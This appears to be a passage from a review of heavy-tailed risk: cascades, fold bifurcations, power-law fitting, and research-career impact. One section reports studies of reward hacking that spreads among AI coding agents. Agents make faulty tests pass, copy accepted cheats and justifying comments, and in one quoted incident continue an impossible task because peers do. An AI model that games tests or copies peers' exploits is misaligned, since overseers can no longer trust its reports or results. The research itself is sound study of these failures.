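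A simplified version of the argument shows how this leads to a power law. Suppose hazard i occurs with probability p_i, and spending r_i on protection limits its damage to 1/r_i. With a fixed total budget, the average damage is smallest when r_i is proportional to √p_i. A hazard that is 10,000 times rarer than another then gets a hundredth of the protection and does 100 times the damage. If each hazard on a long list is half as probable as the one before, damage has a power-law tail with an exponent of 2, even though the probabilities fall exponentially.

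A design like this is fragile if the hazards change. Suppose one hazard does 1 unit of damage each time it occurs, while another is 10,000 times rarer and does 100 units. The rare hazard adds only 1% to the average damage. If it became as common as the first, the average would rise about a hundredfold.

The two theories imply different causes for large events. In a sandpile, the grain that starts the largest avalanche is no different from any other, and the avalanche's size depends on the pile's condition. In Carlson and Doyle's forest, large fires start from sparks that the planner considered unlikely. Newman lists both theories among the candidates for a universal explanation of power laws, but adds that most researchers expect different mechanisms in different systems.

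### Blackouts as a test case

Power grids are a natural test because their failures cascade and engineers design them carefully. Stephenson and Macomber (2026), in *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines*, report that blackout sizes follow a power law but give no exponent. They also describe 2007 work by Dobson and colleagues in which grids drift toward a critical point as demand grows and safety margins shrink. If large blackouts then lead companies to add capacity, m would fall again, and the grid would stay near the critical point, much as a sandpile does.

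Highly optimized tolerance also fits large blackouts. Engineers commonly require a grid to survive the loss of any single major component, so a large blackout usually needs several failures together. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees while a software fault kept the control room's alarms from working. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The trigger was ordinary, as in a sandpile, but the safeguards had not covered that combination of failures.

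A third possibility is that m varies with demand. A grid may be far below the critical point on a mild night and close to it on a hot afternoon, and pooling blackouts from both would produce a heavy tail without self-organization.

A power law in blackout sizes is therefore weak evidence for any of the three. Better evidence would come from estimates of m at different levels of demand. If variation in m explains the tail, the tail should be much thinner among blackouts that began under similar demand. If the grid organizes itself, m should rise back toward 1 in the years after an upgrade. If design explains the tail, large blackouts should start from different causes than small ones.

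When m is 0.99, cascades with fewer than 100 events are 93% of all cascades but contain only about 7% of all events, so preventing all of them would reduce total harm by about 7%. Prevention could even make matters much worse if operators felt safer as a result and ran the system closer to its limits. If m rose to 0.995, the mean cascade would double in size and the cutoff would rise from 20,000 to 80,000 events.

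Removing grains from the overloaded sites of a sandpile suppresses small avalanches and makes the pile safer. Propping those sites up also suppresses small avalanches, but it leaves the grains in place, and they still have to reach the edge eventually. The average number of topplings per grain therefore stays the same in the long run, so if fewer happen in small avalanches, more must happen in large ones. Similarly, putting out every small forest fire lets dead wood accumulate, while a controlled burn removes it. Suppressing small failures therefore leads to larger ones if it leaves the load in place or encourages people to add more, but not if it removes the load.

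### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Teams of AI agents read and reuse one another's work, so errors can spread between them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with 20,111 agents using six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Agents were told not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

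In the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. The cheating rate was 94% among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4% among those who saw only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

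Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. One accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's rate from 9% to 86%.

These figures measure how agents respond after seeing a cheat. The branching ratio also depends on how many agents see each cheat, so Vaid's network experiment is more relevant. It used 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

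Copying probably doesn't explain all of this. Excluding the planted agents, each network had 191 members, so 11% is about 21 cheaters. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the first cheats must have had another source. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did when the record was empty. This suggests that many agents were reacting to the same obstacle.

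On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although the networks had the same design and a planted cheater. The branching ratio was effectively zero on that problem, so the ratio depends heavily on the task. Vaid's article gives the share of agents who cheated, but not how many further cheats each cheat triggered. Twelve networks are also too few to show a distribution of cascade sizes.

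### Attempts to measure the branching ratio

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, come closest to measuring m for misbehaviour. They trained coding agents that learned to cheat an automated grader, then gave those agents' accepted solutions to untrained agents as examples for new tasks. Each untrained agent's accepted solutions then became examples for the next agent, through a chain of six.

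Their propagation factor is kθ/u, where k is the number of examples each agent reads, θ is the chance that an agent cheats after reading exactly one cheat among them, and u is the chance that it passes the grader when none of the examples is a cheat. Later agents read each accepted solution k/u times on average, because they reuse each one more often when few attempts pass. Each reading of a cheat leads to a new cheat with probability θ, so while cheats are rare, the factor is exactly the branching ratio.

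For Gemini-3.1-Pro on hard tasks, Hu and colleagues estimate a factor of 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the copied code contained comments that justified the cheat. Without such comments the factor was below 1, as it was for the same model on the full set of tasks and for Gemini-3.5-Flash on both sets. If the number of copies followed a Poisson distribution, one justified cheat would have a 54% chance of starting a lasting cascade at the low end of the interval and a 96% chance at the central estimate. In a system this far above the critical point, lasting cascades take over the system and cascade sizes do not follow a power law.

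The justifications became more common and more persuasive along the chain, so the branching ratio rose as the cascade continued. This can't happen in the simple model. A harm that becomes harder to contain as it grows poses the same danger.

Hu and colleagues also tested the threshold by adding honest solutions to the pool agents took their examples from. They calculated that the cheats would begin to die out when honest additions made up about 53% of candidate solutions. Cheating grew when they added none and persisted at 36%, but declined at 53% and 69%. This is better evidence than a fitted curve, because they changed m directly and the cascades responded roughly as predicted.

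In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead AI agents to pass them on. If an idea passes to another agent with probability p in each meeting, it tends to spread when each agent meets more than 1/p others, which is more than five when p is 20%. Some ideas kept spreading through ten agents even as their original content faded. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions almost completely protected it.

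In *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a single false claim spread through small teams of agents. The fitted chance that one agent passed the claim to another in a given round ranged from 37% to 92%, depending on how the team was organized. The chance that an agent dropped it was at most 2.5% per round. The claim ended up in 82% to 100% of agents, so these teams were also far from a critical point.

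Xie and colleagues' condition for growth is that the transmission rate times the network's spectral radius exceeds the recovery rate. The spectral radius measures how strongly a network amplifies a signal over many rounds. It is zero for a one-way chain, because nothing returns to an earlier agent, but an error can still reach every agent in the chain. A short pipeline that doesn't meet the growth condition therefore isn't necessarily safe.

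Tests of single agents may be enough to measure m, without experiments on whole networks. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) uses such tests to predict how posts spread through networks of language-model agents. The predictions closely match the simulated networks, but only if the tests record both how many of an agent's contacts have shared a post and how many contacts it has in total.

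Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, report cascade sizes for coordination rather than errors. They recorded how tasks, revisions and objections led to further activity among 8 to 512 agents. The total activity set off by one initial claim followed a power law with a cutoff and a converted tail exponent of 1.22. They argue that such systems operate near the critical point, but a simple critical branching process has an exponent of 0.5. Variation in m, which can give an exponent of 1, or preferential attachment to claims that are already active would fit the measured exponent better.

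Their estimates are also strangely regular. Changing the network from a chain to a star lowers the fitted exponent by exactly 0.16 in all 16 combinations of four event types and four task types. The other differences between networks are equally uniform. Separate fits to noisy data would not normally agree to two decimal places, so these exponents need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

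Real incidents are harder to interpret than experiments. Redwood Research quotes the reasoning of an agent involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is not yet clear how strongly misbehavior spread between agents in an incident involving OpenAI's agents. Agents probably found the shared message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have both gathered misbehaving agents and influenced them.

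When agents share a library, one cheat can trigger dozens of others directly, without a chain of agents passing it along. tbreak describes an experiment with 100 agents in which one agent's exploit helped the group clear its last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, but they had no means of stopping it. In such cases, what matters is how many agents read the library, which can be all the agents in the system.

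These experiments show that errors and cheating can spread among AI agents with m well above 1 in some conditions and near 0 in others. None shows a system in which m stays close to 1. A heavy tail of harmful cascades would require either such a system or a suitable mixture of conditions.

### Folds and sudden jumps

Some systems can change abruptly without a chain of separate events. Such a system is like a ball resting in a valley, with a ridge between it and a second valley. As an outside condition changes, the valley floor rises toward the top of the ridge until the two meet and disappear. The ball then rolls into the second valley. Mathematicians call this disappearance of a stable state a fold bifurcation.

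A standard example is

dx/dt = α + x − x³,

where x is the state of the system and α is the condition that changes, called the control parameter. When α lies between −0.385 and 0.385, the system has two stable states. If it starts in the lower one and α rises slowly past 0.385, that state vanishes at x = −0.58 and the system moves to x = 1.15. Lowering α slightly does not reverse the jump, because the upper state survives until α falls below −0.385.

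Stephenson and Macomber give the Atlantic circulation as an example. In a simple 1961 model, it can be either strong or collapsed. A comparison of eleven later climate models found that, in all of them, returning conditions to what they were just before the collapse is not enough to restore the circulation.

A fold can turn a very small change in α into a large change in outcome. In the example above, the jump is always about 1.73, however slightly α exceeds the threshold. A fold can therefore cause a catastrophe without making the sizes of catastrophes heavy-tailed.

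### Perrier's theorem

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive a heavy tail from a threshold. In this model the loss Y is zero while α is below a threshold α_c, and above it the loss depends on the system's new state. Perrier leaves open what α stands for in an AI system, but suggests computing power or the intensity of attacks, among other things. The theorem states that for large y,

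P(Y > y) = P(α ≥ α_c + η(y)),

where η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. Perrier concludes that limiting the chance of an extreme loss is practically the same as limiting the chance of crossing the threshold.

That cannot be right for finite losses. As y grows, the right-hand side approaches the chance of crossing the threshold, which is a fixed positive number, while the survival function on the left must fall to zero. The mistake is in the direction of the inequality. Perrier's proof assumes that the state becomes infinite as α approaches the threshold from above, so the largest losses come from values of α just past the threshold. A loss above y therefore requires α to lie between α_c and α_c + η(y).

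With that correction, the argument does produce a power law. Suppose the state grows like (α − α_c)^(−b) near the threshold, and the loss is the state raised to the power q. Then η(y) is proportional to y^(−1/(bq)). If α has a positive probability density f at the threshold, the chance of landing in so narrow an interval is about f times its width, so

P(Y > y) ∝ y^(−1/(bq)).

The tail exponent is 1/(bq), even if α itself has a thin tail. When b and q are both 1, the exponent is 1.

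The assumption is unusual for a catastrophe because it means that barely crossing the threshold does more damage than crossing it by a wide margin. It does suit cascades below the threshold, because their mean size, 1/(1 − m), grows without bound as m rises to 1. If m varies randomly and has a positive density near 1, the mean size has a power-law tail with an exponent of 1.

Perrier's example is a fold, and it does not meet the assumption. Its potential (the landscape in the valley picture) is x³ − αx. The only stable state is x = √(α/3), which exists when α is positive. This state starts from zero at the threshold, α = 0, and grows only as the square root of α. A large loss therefore requires α to be far above the threshold, so the tail of the loss depends on the tail of α. The example also has no stable state below the threshold, where the model requires a safe one.

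| Distribution of α above the threshold | Loss proportional to the state | Loss proportional to the state's fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| has a maximum | has a maximum | has a maximum |
| exponential | thin, like e^(−y²) | stretched exponential, like e^(−√y) |
| power law with exponent a | power law with exponent 2a | power law with exponent a/2 |

The loss follows a power law only if α already does. Even then the result is doubtful, because the square-root formula applies near the threshold, while the largest losses come from values of α far from it.

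Perrier advises finding such parameters and keeping them well below their thresholds. This advice doesn't depend on the theorem, because if crossing a threshold would cause a catastrophe, reducing the chance of crossing it reduces the risk whatever the shape of the tail. But the theorem gives no reason to expect AI losses to follow a power law unless someone identifies a quantity that diverges.

### When slow recovery gives a warning

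As a system approaches some thresholds, it recovers more slowly from disturbances, which provides a warning. Physicists call this critical slowing down. A ball pushed aside in a valley, for example, takes longer to return to the bottom as the valley becomes shallower. Near a fold, the recovery time is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the distance of the control parameter from the threshold, so recovery takes ten times as long when the distance has shrunk to a hundredth.

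Observers can look for slower recovery without pushing the system, because small random disturbances are always present. If the recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.1 per day while the disturbances stay the same, the variance of the state rises tenfold, and the correlation between one day's value and the next rises from 0.37 to 0.90.

Cascades show a similar slowdown near the critical point. Below that point, the average number of new events is multiplied by m, which is less than 1, in each generation. The average takes about 7 generations to halve when m is 0.9 and about 69 when m is 0.99. According to Stephenson and Macomber, power engineers use lengthening recovery times as a warning of cascading failure.

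The method assumes that the system approaches the threshold slowly and that disturbances are small. A large shock can push the ball over the ridge while the valley is still deep. If α changes faster than the system recovers, the jump may come before a trend appears in the data. Larger outside disturbances can also cause false alarms, because they raise the variance even when the threshold is no closer. In a system that organizes itself to a critical point, recovery is always slow, so slow recovery can't be used to predict when a large event is coming.

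Abrupt changes are a particular problem with AI agents. In one of Vaid's experiments, 4 of 68 agents cheated without a sentence explaining that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated with it. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, comments in the copied code raised the branching ratio from below 1 to about 3.4. A new prompt or model version could push a system across the threshold in a single step, even though measurements made the day before would show normal recovery.

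## Heavy-tailed research impact and the advice drawn from it

Research careers leave dated public records, so the 2022 post's claims about them are easier to test than claims about catastrophes. The post draws practical advice from each of the three processes.

If factors such as time and taste multiply, a researcher needs a reasonable amount of each. Someone who scores 10 and 1 on two factors has a higher sum than someone who scores 5 and 5, but a product of only 10 rather than 25. The post therefore advises against choosing people for intelligence or programming skill alone. It applies the same reasoning to teams, where a group of mathematics-olympiad medallists may achieve less than one with more varied skills.

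The post concludes from preferential attachment that doing very well early in a career helps a lot. Along with its rule of choosing problems between order and chaos, it advises researchers to build metrics for confused fields, keep a list of ideas that don't work yet, and depart from convention in only one or two ways per project. More departures may baffle readers, but a project with none will not be original. The post supports this advice with examples rather than data on careers.

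### A personal factor times luck

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) fitted a multiplicative model to the careers of 2,887 physicists. Each had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and no gap longer than five years. The study measured a paper's impact by its number of citations after ten years.

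A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in the sequence, a pattern that Sinatra and colleagues call the random-impact rule. They first tried a model in which every paper draws its citations from the same distribution, whoever writes it. That model could not reproduce how the citations of a physicist's best paper rose with the number and success of the others. They replaced it with

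c = Q · p,

where c is a paper's citations, Q is a personal factor that stays fixed throughout a career, and p is luck, which each paper draws afresh from a distribution common to everyone.

Both factors are roughly lognormal. The variance of the logarithm is 0.21 for Q and 0.93 for p, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variation. By these figures, a physicist in the top 1% for Q gets about 2.9 times as many citations per paper as a typical physicist. A paper in the top 1% for luck gets about 9.4 times as many as its author's typical paper.

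There is good evidence that the two factors multiply. When Sinatra and colleagues divided each physicist's citations by Q, the distributions nearly coincided, which would not happen if a high Q added a fixed number of citations. Writing more papers also helps physicists with a high Q more. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect about 30 citations for the best one, and doubling the number of papers adds about seven. A physicist with a Q of 10 can expect 250 citations for the best of 100 papers, and doubling the number adds more than 50.

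This supports only part of the post's argument. Q is a single number calculated from citations, and the study did not measure drive, taste or computing power, so it cannot show that they multiply. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected a scientist's institution or education. *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) argues that Q may be closer to marketing ability. "Luck" is also a loose label, since it covers everything that varies between one person's papers, including an unusually good choice of problem.

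The fitted model also implies less inequality than the post assumes in saying that most of the value comes from a small amount of research. The model's distributions of citations across papers and across physicists are both heavy-tailed, but a few cases don't dominate either one. With these variances, the top 1% of papers would receive about 10% of citations, and the top 1% of physicists would receive about 7%, even after allowing for differences in how much they publish.

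Luck's share is smaller in later estimates. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the model to 28 creative fields, including the work of 1.2 million scientists. In the sciences, luck's share of the variation ranged from 52% in theoretical computer science to 56% in space science and astronomy. The 2016 estimate may have been higher because its sample contained only physicists with long careers, who may resemble one another more than scientists in general do.

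The more luck affects citations, the more papers it takes to judge a researcher. With the 2016 variances, luck accounts for nearly half of the variation in physicists' average log citations after five papers, and about 18% after twenty. The post's writers concede that taste, drive and creativity take a long time to judge. Even twenty papers leave more uncertainty than the model allows for. When Sinatra and colleagues used twenty papers to predict a later citation score, 71% of physicists fell within two standard deviations of the prediction, compared with the roughly 95% expected if the model's margins of error were right.

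### Just above and just below the funding line

People who succeed early often succeed later. This could be because early success helps them or because they were better all along. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, found a way to separate the two explanations. The main Dutch research funder gives early-career grants of €250,000 to recent PhDs whose evaluation scores exceed a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are almost equally good, so which of them win is close to random.

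Over the next eight years, excluding the first grant, the narrow winners received more than twice as much grant money as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. The winners were also more likely to be full professors 10 to 16 years after the competition (28% against 19%).

Money, reputation and willingness to apply again could each produce such a gap. If the first grant had paid for better research, winners just above the cutoff should have had more publications or citations than applicants just below it, but Bol and colleagues found no such difference. The money could still have given winners time to write a stronger proposal.

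Willingness to apply explains part of the gap. Of the narrow winners, 59% applied for a mid-career grant and 26% won one, while 40% of the narrow losers applied and 10% won. So about 44% of the winners who applied were successful, compared with 25% of the losers. If both groups had applied equally often, the gap in grants won would have been 30–50% smaller, depending on which group's success rate we use. The rest of the gap is consistent with winners having a reputational advantage, but people chose whether to apply again, so the winners and losers who did may be different kinds of people.

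The effect is weaker elsewhere. Across 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America, 20% of applicants just above the estimated funding line later won another grant, compared with 18% of those just below, a difference that could be due to chance. In a model of all 109,624 applications, funded researchers were more likely to apply again within five years (36% against 29%), but their earlier grants did not reliably raise their review scores. Reapplication therefore looks like the more general mechanism, and the reputation effect may be specific to the Dutch programme.

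None of this shows that early success increases the impact of later research. If one success made the next more likely, citations per paper should have risen after the physicists' most cited papers, but they did not. However, that sample left out people who quit early, and early success may matter most by keeping people in research.

The evidence from software careers is less settled. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) measured impact by how many other packages came to depend on a contributor's work. A contributor's biggest hit again came at an almost random point in their career. In the main analysis, a stable personal factor explained about a fifth of the correlation between a person's successive works, and the rest looked like momentum that fades. But when Ibrahim and Zaki removed data interpolated across a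 gap in the records, the stable share rose to 35% in one half of the sample and 100% in the other. They detected no change in how much the personal factor mattered after the release of ChatGPT, although their test could have missed a fairly large one.

Institutions can also determine when people do their best work. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues tracked 12,611 US academics over the five years before and the five years after they gained tenure, a permanent job. Their most cited papers tended to come before tenure, while comparison groups outside the tenure system followed the random-impact rule.

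"Do well early" is therefore reasonable career advice, but weak advice for a field as a whole, because a funder with a fixed budget can only give one applicant an early win by turning down another. Bol and colleagues more usefully suggest telling rejected applicants how close they came, so that good ones don't give up.

### One or two departures from convention

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013) provides the closest evidence for the post's third piece of advice. Uzzi et al. studied the reference lists of 17.9 million papers and compared how often each pair of journals was cited together with how often it would be if citations were shuffled at random. They called a paper conventional if its median pair was more common than that of most papers, and novel if at least about a tenth of its pairs were rarer than expected by chance. A "hit" was a paper in the top 5% for citations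 after eight years.

| Kind of paper | Share of papers | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| conventional, with some novel pairs | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| conventional only | 44% | 5.8% |
| novel only | 26% | 5.3% |
| neither | 23% | 2.1% |

*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reproduces the pattern with another database and finds it in each of six decades. The pattern fits the advice to add a little novelty to a mostly familiar project. However, unusual journal pairs are only a rough measure of unconventional research, and scientists who write such papers may differ in other ways. By the table's figures, about 88% of hits come from the other three groups. A higher chance of passing a fixed threshold also doesn't establish a heavier tail.

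Other results suggest that larger departures from previous work don't lead to more citations. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) uses a language model to classify the novelty of 15,322 articles from *Nature Communications*. Articles with new results alone received more citations than those with new theory, methods and results together. These two groups made up 98% of the sample, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about papers with exactly two kinds of novelty. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that doctoral students who switched fields were less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional impact. Tripodi and colleagues found that academics did more novel work after tenure but produced fewer highly cited papers.

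The post also lists questions for recognising a problem at the edge of chaos. A researcher can answer some in advance, such as whether the area has seen substantial developments in the past year. Others depend on hindsight. One is whether somebody has almost made an idea work, but a near miss and a dead end can look alike until someone succeeds. Another is whether a new area is merely unexplored or has been confused for a long time, and a young field may be both. A fair test would have researchers rate a list of open problems now, seal the ratings and compare them with progress several years later, but nobody appears to have done this.

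The advice to build metrics has a similar gap. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and draw in large communities. But the familiar examples are benchmarks that succeeded. Estimating the return on building one would require also counting the benchmarks that nobody used.

### What citations and surviving careers leave out

Nearly all of this evidence uses citations or similar measures of impact. *Social Physics* (2026) lists the usual problems: citation habits differ between fields and periods, databases have gaps, and impact is not the same as quality. Rankings used to decide jobs and funding also encourage people to pursue the measure itself, an instance of Goodhart's law.

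Citations may even create the appearance of a personal factor. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) cites studies of how misprints spread through reference lists, which suggest that writers copy about 80% of citations from other papers. It shows that an extended copying model could also explain why some scientists have a disproportionate share of highly cited papers. A further difficulty in AI safety is that work that prevents an accident may leave no visible event to credit.

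Survivorship bias affects the advice as well as the data. Suppose 1,000 researchers take a risky approach and 10 become famous, while another 1,000 take a safe approach and 5 do. If the famous researchers each recommend the approach they took, two thirds of them will recommend risk, although 990 of the 1,000 who took it did not become famous. To judge the advice, a newcomer would also need to know what happened to those 990.

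### When large impact is harmful

The effect of research can be negative, unlike a citation count. Drive, talent and computing power make a project's effects larger, whether good or bad. The post therefore says that safety research must avoid speeding up general AI capabilities. One of its examples is training models on human preferences. People prefer smarter models, so this training can make a system more capable as well as better behaved.

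Heavy tails make the problem worse. Suppose four in five safety projects do good, one in five does harm, and the median harm is as large as the median benefit. Suppose also that both are lognormally distributed, with a log standard deviation of 1 for benefits and 2 for harms. The mean benefit is then about 1.6 times the median and the mean harm about 7.4 times, so the projects do more harm than good overall. Someone who looked at a handful of ordinary projects would probably conclude the opposite. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the distribution of harm from safety research.

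The post's remedy is to measure how a safety method affects general capabilities as well as safety. Its example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Image classifiers with higher general accuracy also tend to detect anomalies better, so a method can improve detection just by making the classifier more capable. If the trend in the post held, even perfect accuracy would raise the detection score to only about 88%, so further progress would need methods that improve detection specifically.

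This check can catch a method that raises capabilities immediately, but it is much less useful for an idea whose harm comes from what others build on it years later. The largest harms are likely to come from such ideas, because later work can multiply the effect of the original.

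## What data can show about tails and their causes

Historians, insurers and engineers keep long lists of wars, epidemics, data breaches and blackouts, but nobody has measured the harm that safety research does. Researchers use these lists to infer the shape of a distribution's tail, and often go on to infer what produced it. However, a few hundred events are rarely enough to establish the shape, and it is hardly ever possible to identify the cause from the shape alone.

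### Why a straight line proves little

Taking the logarithm of a power law's survival function gives

log P(X > x) = a · log L − a · log x,

so a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes shows a straight line with slope −a. Many researchers have plotted their data this way, seen a line and announced a power law. But over a short enough range almost any smooth curve looks straight. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 values above 15 from each of three distributions: a power law, a lognormal and an exponential. All three samples looked roughly straight, and the exponential doesn't even have a heavy tail.

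The slope of the line is also a poor estimate of the exponent. Newman generated a million numbers with a tail exponent of 1.5 and fitted a line to their histogram on logarithmic scales. His estimate was 1.26, with a stated error of only 0.02. In a similar test with 10,000 numbers, Clauset and colleagues got 0.39, which would wrongly imply an infinite mean.

A line fitted to a histogram on logarithmic scales is too flat because of the bins at the far end. The expected count in these bins is typically a small fraction of an event, but each actual bin holds either none or one. Empty bins can't be plotted on a logarithmic scale, so they are left out of the fit, and the bins with one event sit too high.

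### Fitting and testing a power law

Clauset and colleagues recommend first choosing where the tail starts, since most data follow a power law only above some minimum size, x_min. Setting x_min too low includes data that don't follow the power law, while setting it too high discards data that do. They try each observed size as x_min, fit a power law to the data above it, and measure the largest vertical gap between the fitted and observed survival functions. They then keep the x_min with the smallest gap.

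For the n events above x_min, the estimated exponent is

a = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min).

The estimate of the exponent a is one divided by the average of ln(x/x_min), because in a power law that logarithm has an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. On Newman's million numbers the formula gives 1.500. The standard error is about a/√n, where n is the number of tail events, so for an exponent near 1 it is about 0.1 with a hundred events and 0.3 with ten.

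The formula returns an exponent for any data, including data that follow no power law. To test the fit, a computer generates a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law, repeats the fitting procedure on each and records the gap between each set and its own fit. The p-value is the share of artificial sets whose gap is larger than that of the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A high p-value supports the power law, but only weakly if the sample is small, because in their tests samples of 100 lognormal or exponential values usually passed too.

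The last step is to compare the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal. This involves calculating each fitted distribution's likelihood, which is how probable it makes the observed data, and then testing whether chance could explain the difference in likelihoods.

Clauset and colleagues applied these tests to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seven failed the test of fit. Of the 17 that passed, only the word counts in *Moby-Dick* fitted a power law very well and had no plausible alternative distribution. For wars, terrorist attacks and city populations, a lognormal was also plausible.

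Their result for blackouts is awkward for the theories of self-organized criticality and highly optimized tolerance, because both are meant to explain a power law in blackout sizes that may not exist. The data covered 211 US blackouts, 59 of them in the tail, and the exponent was 1.3 with a standard error of 0.3. The comparison could not rule out even an exponential distribution.

### Two tails that agree until they matter

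Suppose losses from some kind of accident, in millions of dollars, follow a lognormal distribution, and their logarithms have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 2 (the values Clauset and colleagues used in their tests). If the records include only losses of at least $15 million, the power law that best fits them has a tail exponent of 1.03.

| Chance that a recorded loss exceeds | Lognormal | Fitted power law |
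|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 53% | 49% |
| $100 million | 14% | 14% |
| $1 billion | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| $10 billion | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 790 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 8,500 |

Among a hundred recorded losses, about one would be expected to exceed $1 billion under the power law and probably none under the lognormal, which is too small a difference to choose between them. Yet a $100 billion loss is about 1,300 times as likely under the power law. The mean recorded loss is $69 million under the lognormal and about $570 million under the power law, but exponents that give an infinite mean are well within the power-law exponent's standard error of 0.1.

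Clauset and colleagues suggest that in such cases researchers should ask which distribution the underlying mechanism makes more likely. That is sensible, but someone who chose the power law because they believed in a mechanism can't then cite the power law as evidence for that mechanism.

### Same tail, different causes

Even a well-established power law is compatible with several causes. The psychologist George Miller pointed out in 1957 that random typing produces an approximate power law in word frequencies. If a monkey types at random on 26 letter keys and a space bar, hitting each equally often, every additional letter makes possible words 26 times as numerous but any particular word 27 times rarer. The word frequencies therefore have a tail exponent of ln 26/ln 27, or about 0.99, although they follow the power law in steps because all words of the same length are equally likely.

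The exponent for *Moby-Dick* is 0.95, close to that of the monkey's text. Simon's preferential-attachment model, which he also applied to words, gives an exponent above 1 when new words appear at a constant rate, so the tail alone favours the monkey model. But in the monkey's text every one-letter word is more common than any three-letter word, while the most common word in *Moby-Dick* is "the", so the monkey model can't explain the book's word frequencies.

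Asking which process is at work may not make sense for Yule's model of plant genera. Each species gives rise to new ones at the same rate, so a genus with ten species gains new ones ten times as fast as a genus with one, which is preferential attachment. The model is also a branching process, because every species produces descendants independently of the others, and it is compounding growth observed at a random age. These are three descriptions of the same equations, so no data could favour one over another. A cascade at the critical point, however, is a different process, with a branching ratio of 1 and a tail exponent of 1/2.

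Where the proposed causes do differ, researchers can separate them by recording how events grow, and better still by interfering with the growth.

| Proposed cause | What to record | What it should show | What should happen after an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| compounding growth that stops at random | the size of every harm over time, including those that stayed small | the same average percentage growth and the same chance of stopping at every size | faster containment thins the tail |
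| preferential attachment | the date of each gain, and the sizes of all competitors at that date | a chance of gaining the next unit proportional to size | hiding popularity makes shares more equal |
| a cascade near the critical point | which event triggered which | a branching ratio close to 1 | slightly weaker links shrink the largest cascades most |

Beare and Toda's study of COVID-19 was convincing because it used growth records of this kind. But researchers can't use such records to separate popularity from quality; for that they need an experiment like the music-market one.

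Altmann (2024) concludes in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* that long-running disputes about such laws come mostly from differences in methods, models and interpretation, and much less from new data. The argument over scale-free networks is a good example.

### Wars

Some of the best data on catastrophic harm come from wars. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) applies the procedure above to the 95 interstate wars that began from 1823 to 2003. The tail contains the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Its exponent is 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07, and the power law passes the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.78). The Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths, belongs to the same power-law tail as the other large wars.

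Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years, including civil wars and mass killings by dictators, and counted many civilian deaths. For the 331 conflicts that killed more than 25,000 people, the tail exponent is about 0.67. Because this is below 1, the mean number of deaths would be infinite if the world's population didn't set a limit.

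Estimates of ancient death tolls can be wrong by a factor of ten, but the tail exponent is robust. Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to a tenth of the tail 100,000 times, and the exponent stayed below 1 in more than 99% of trials. It rose above 1 only when most of the removed conflicts were among the very largest.

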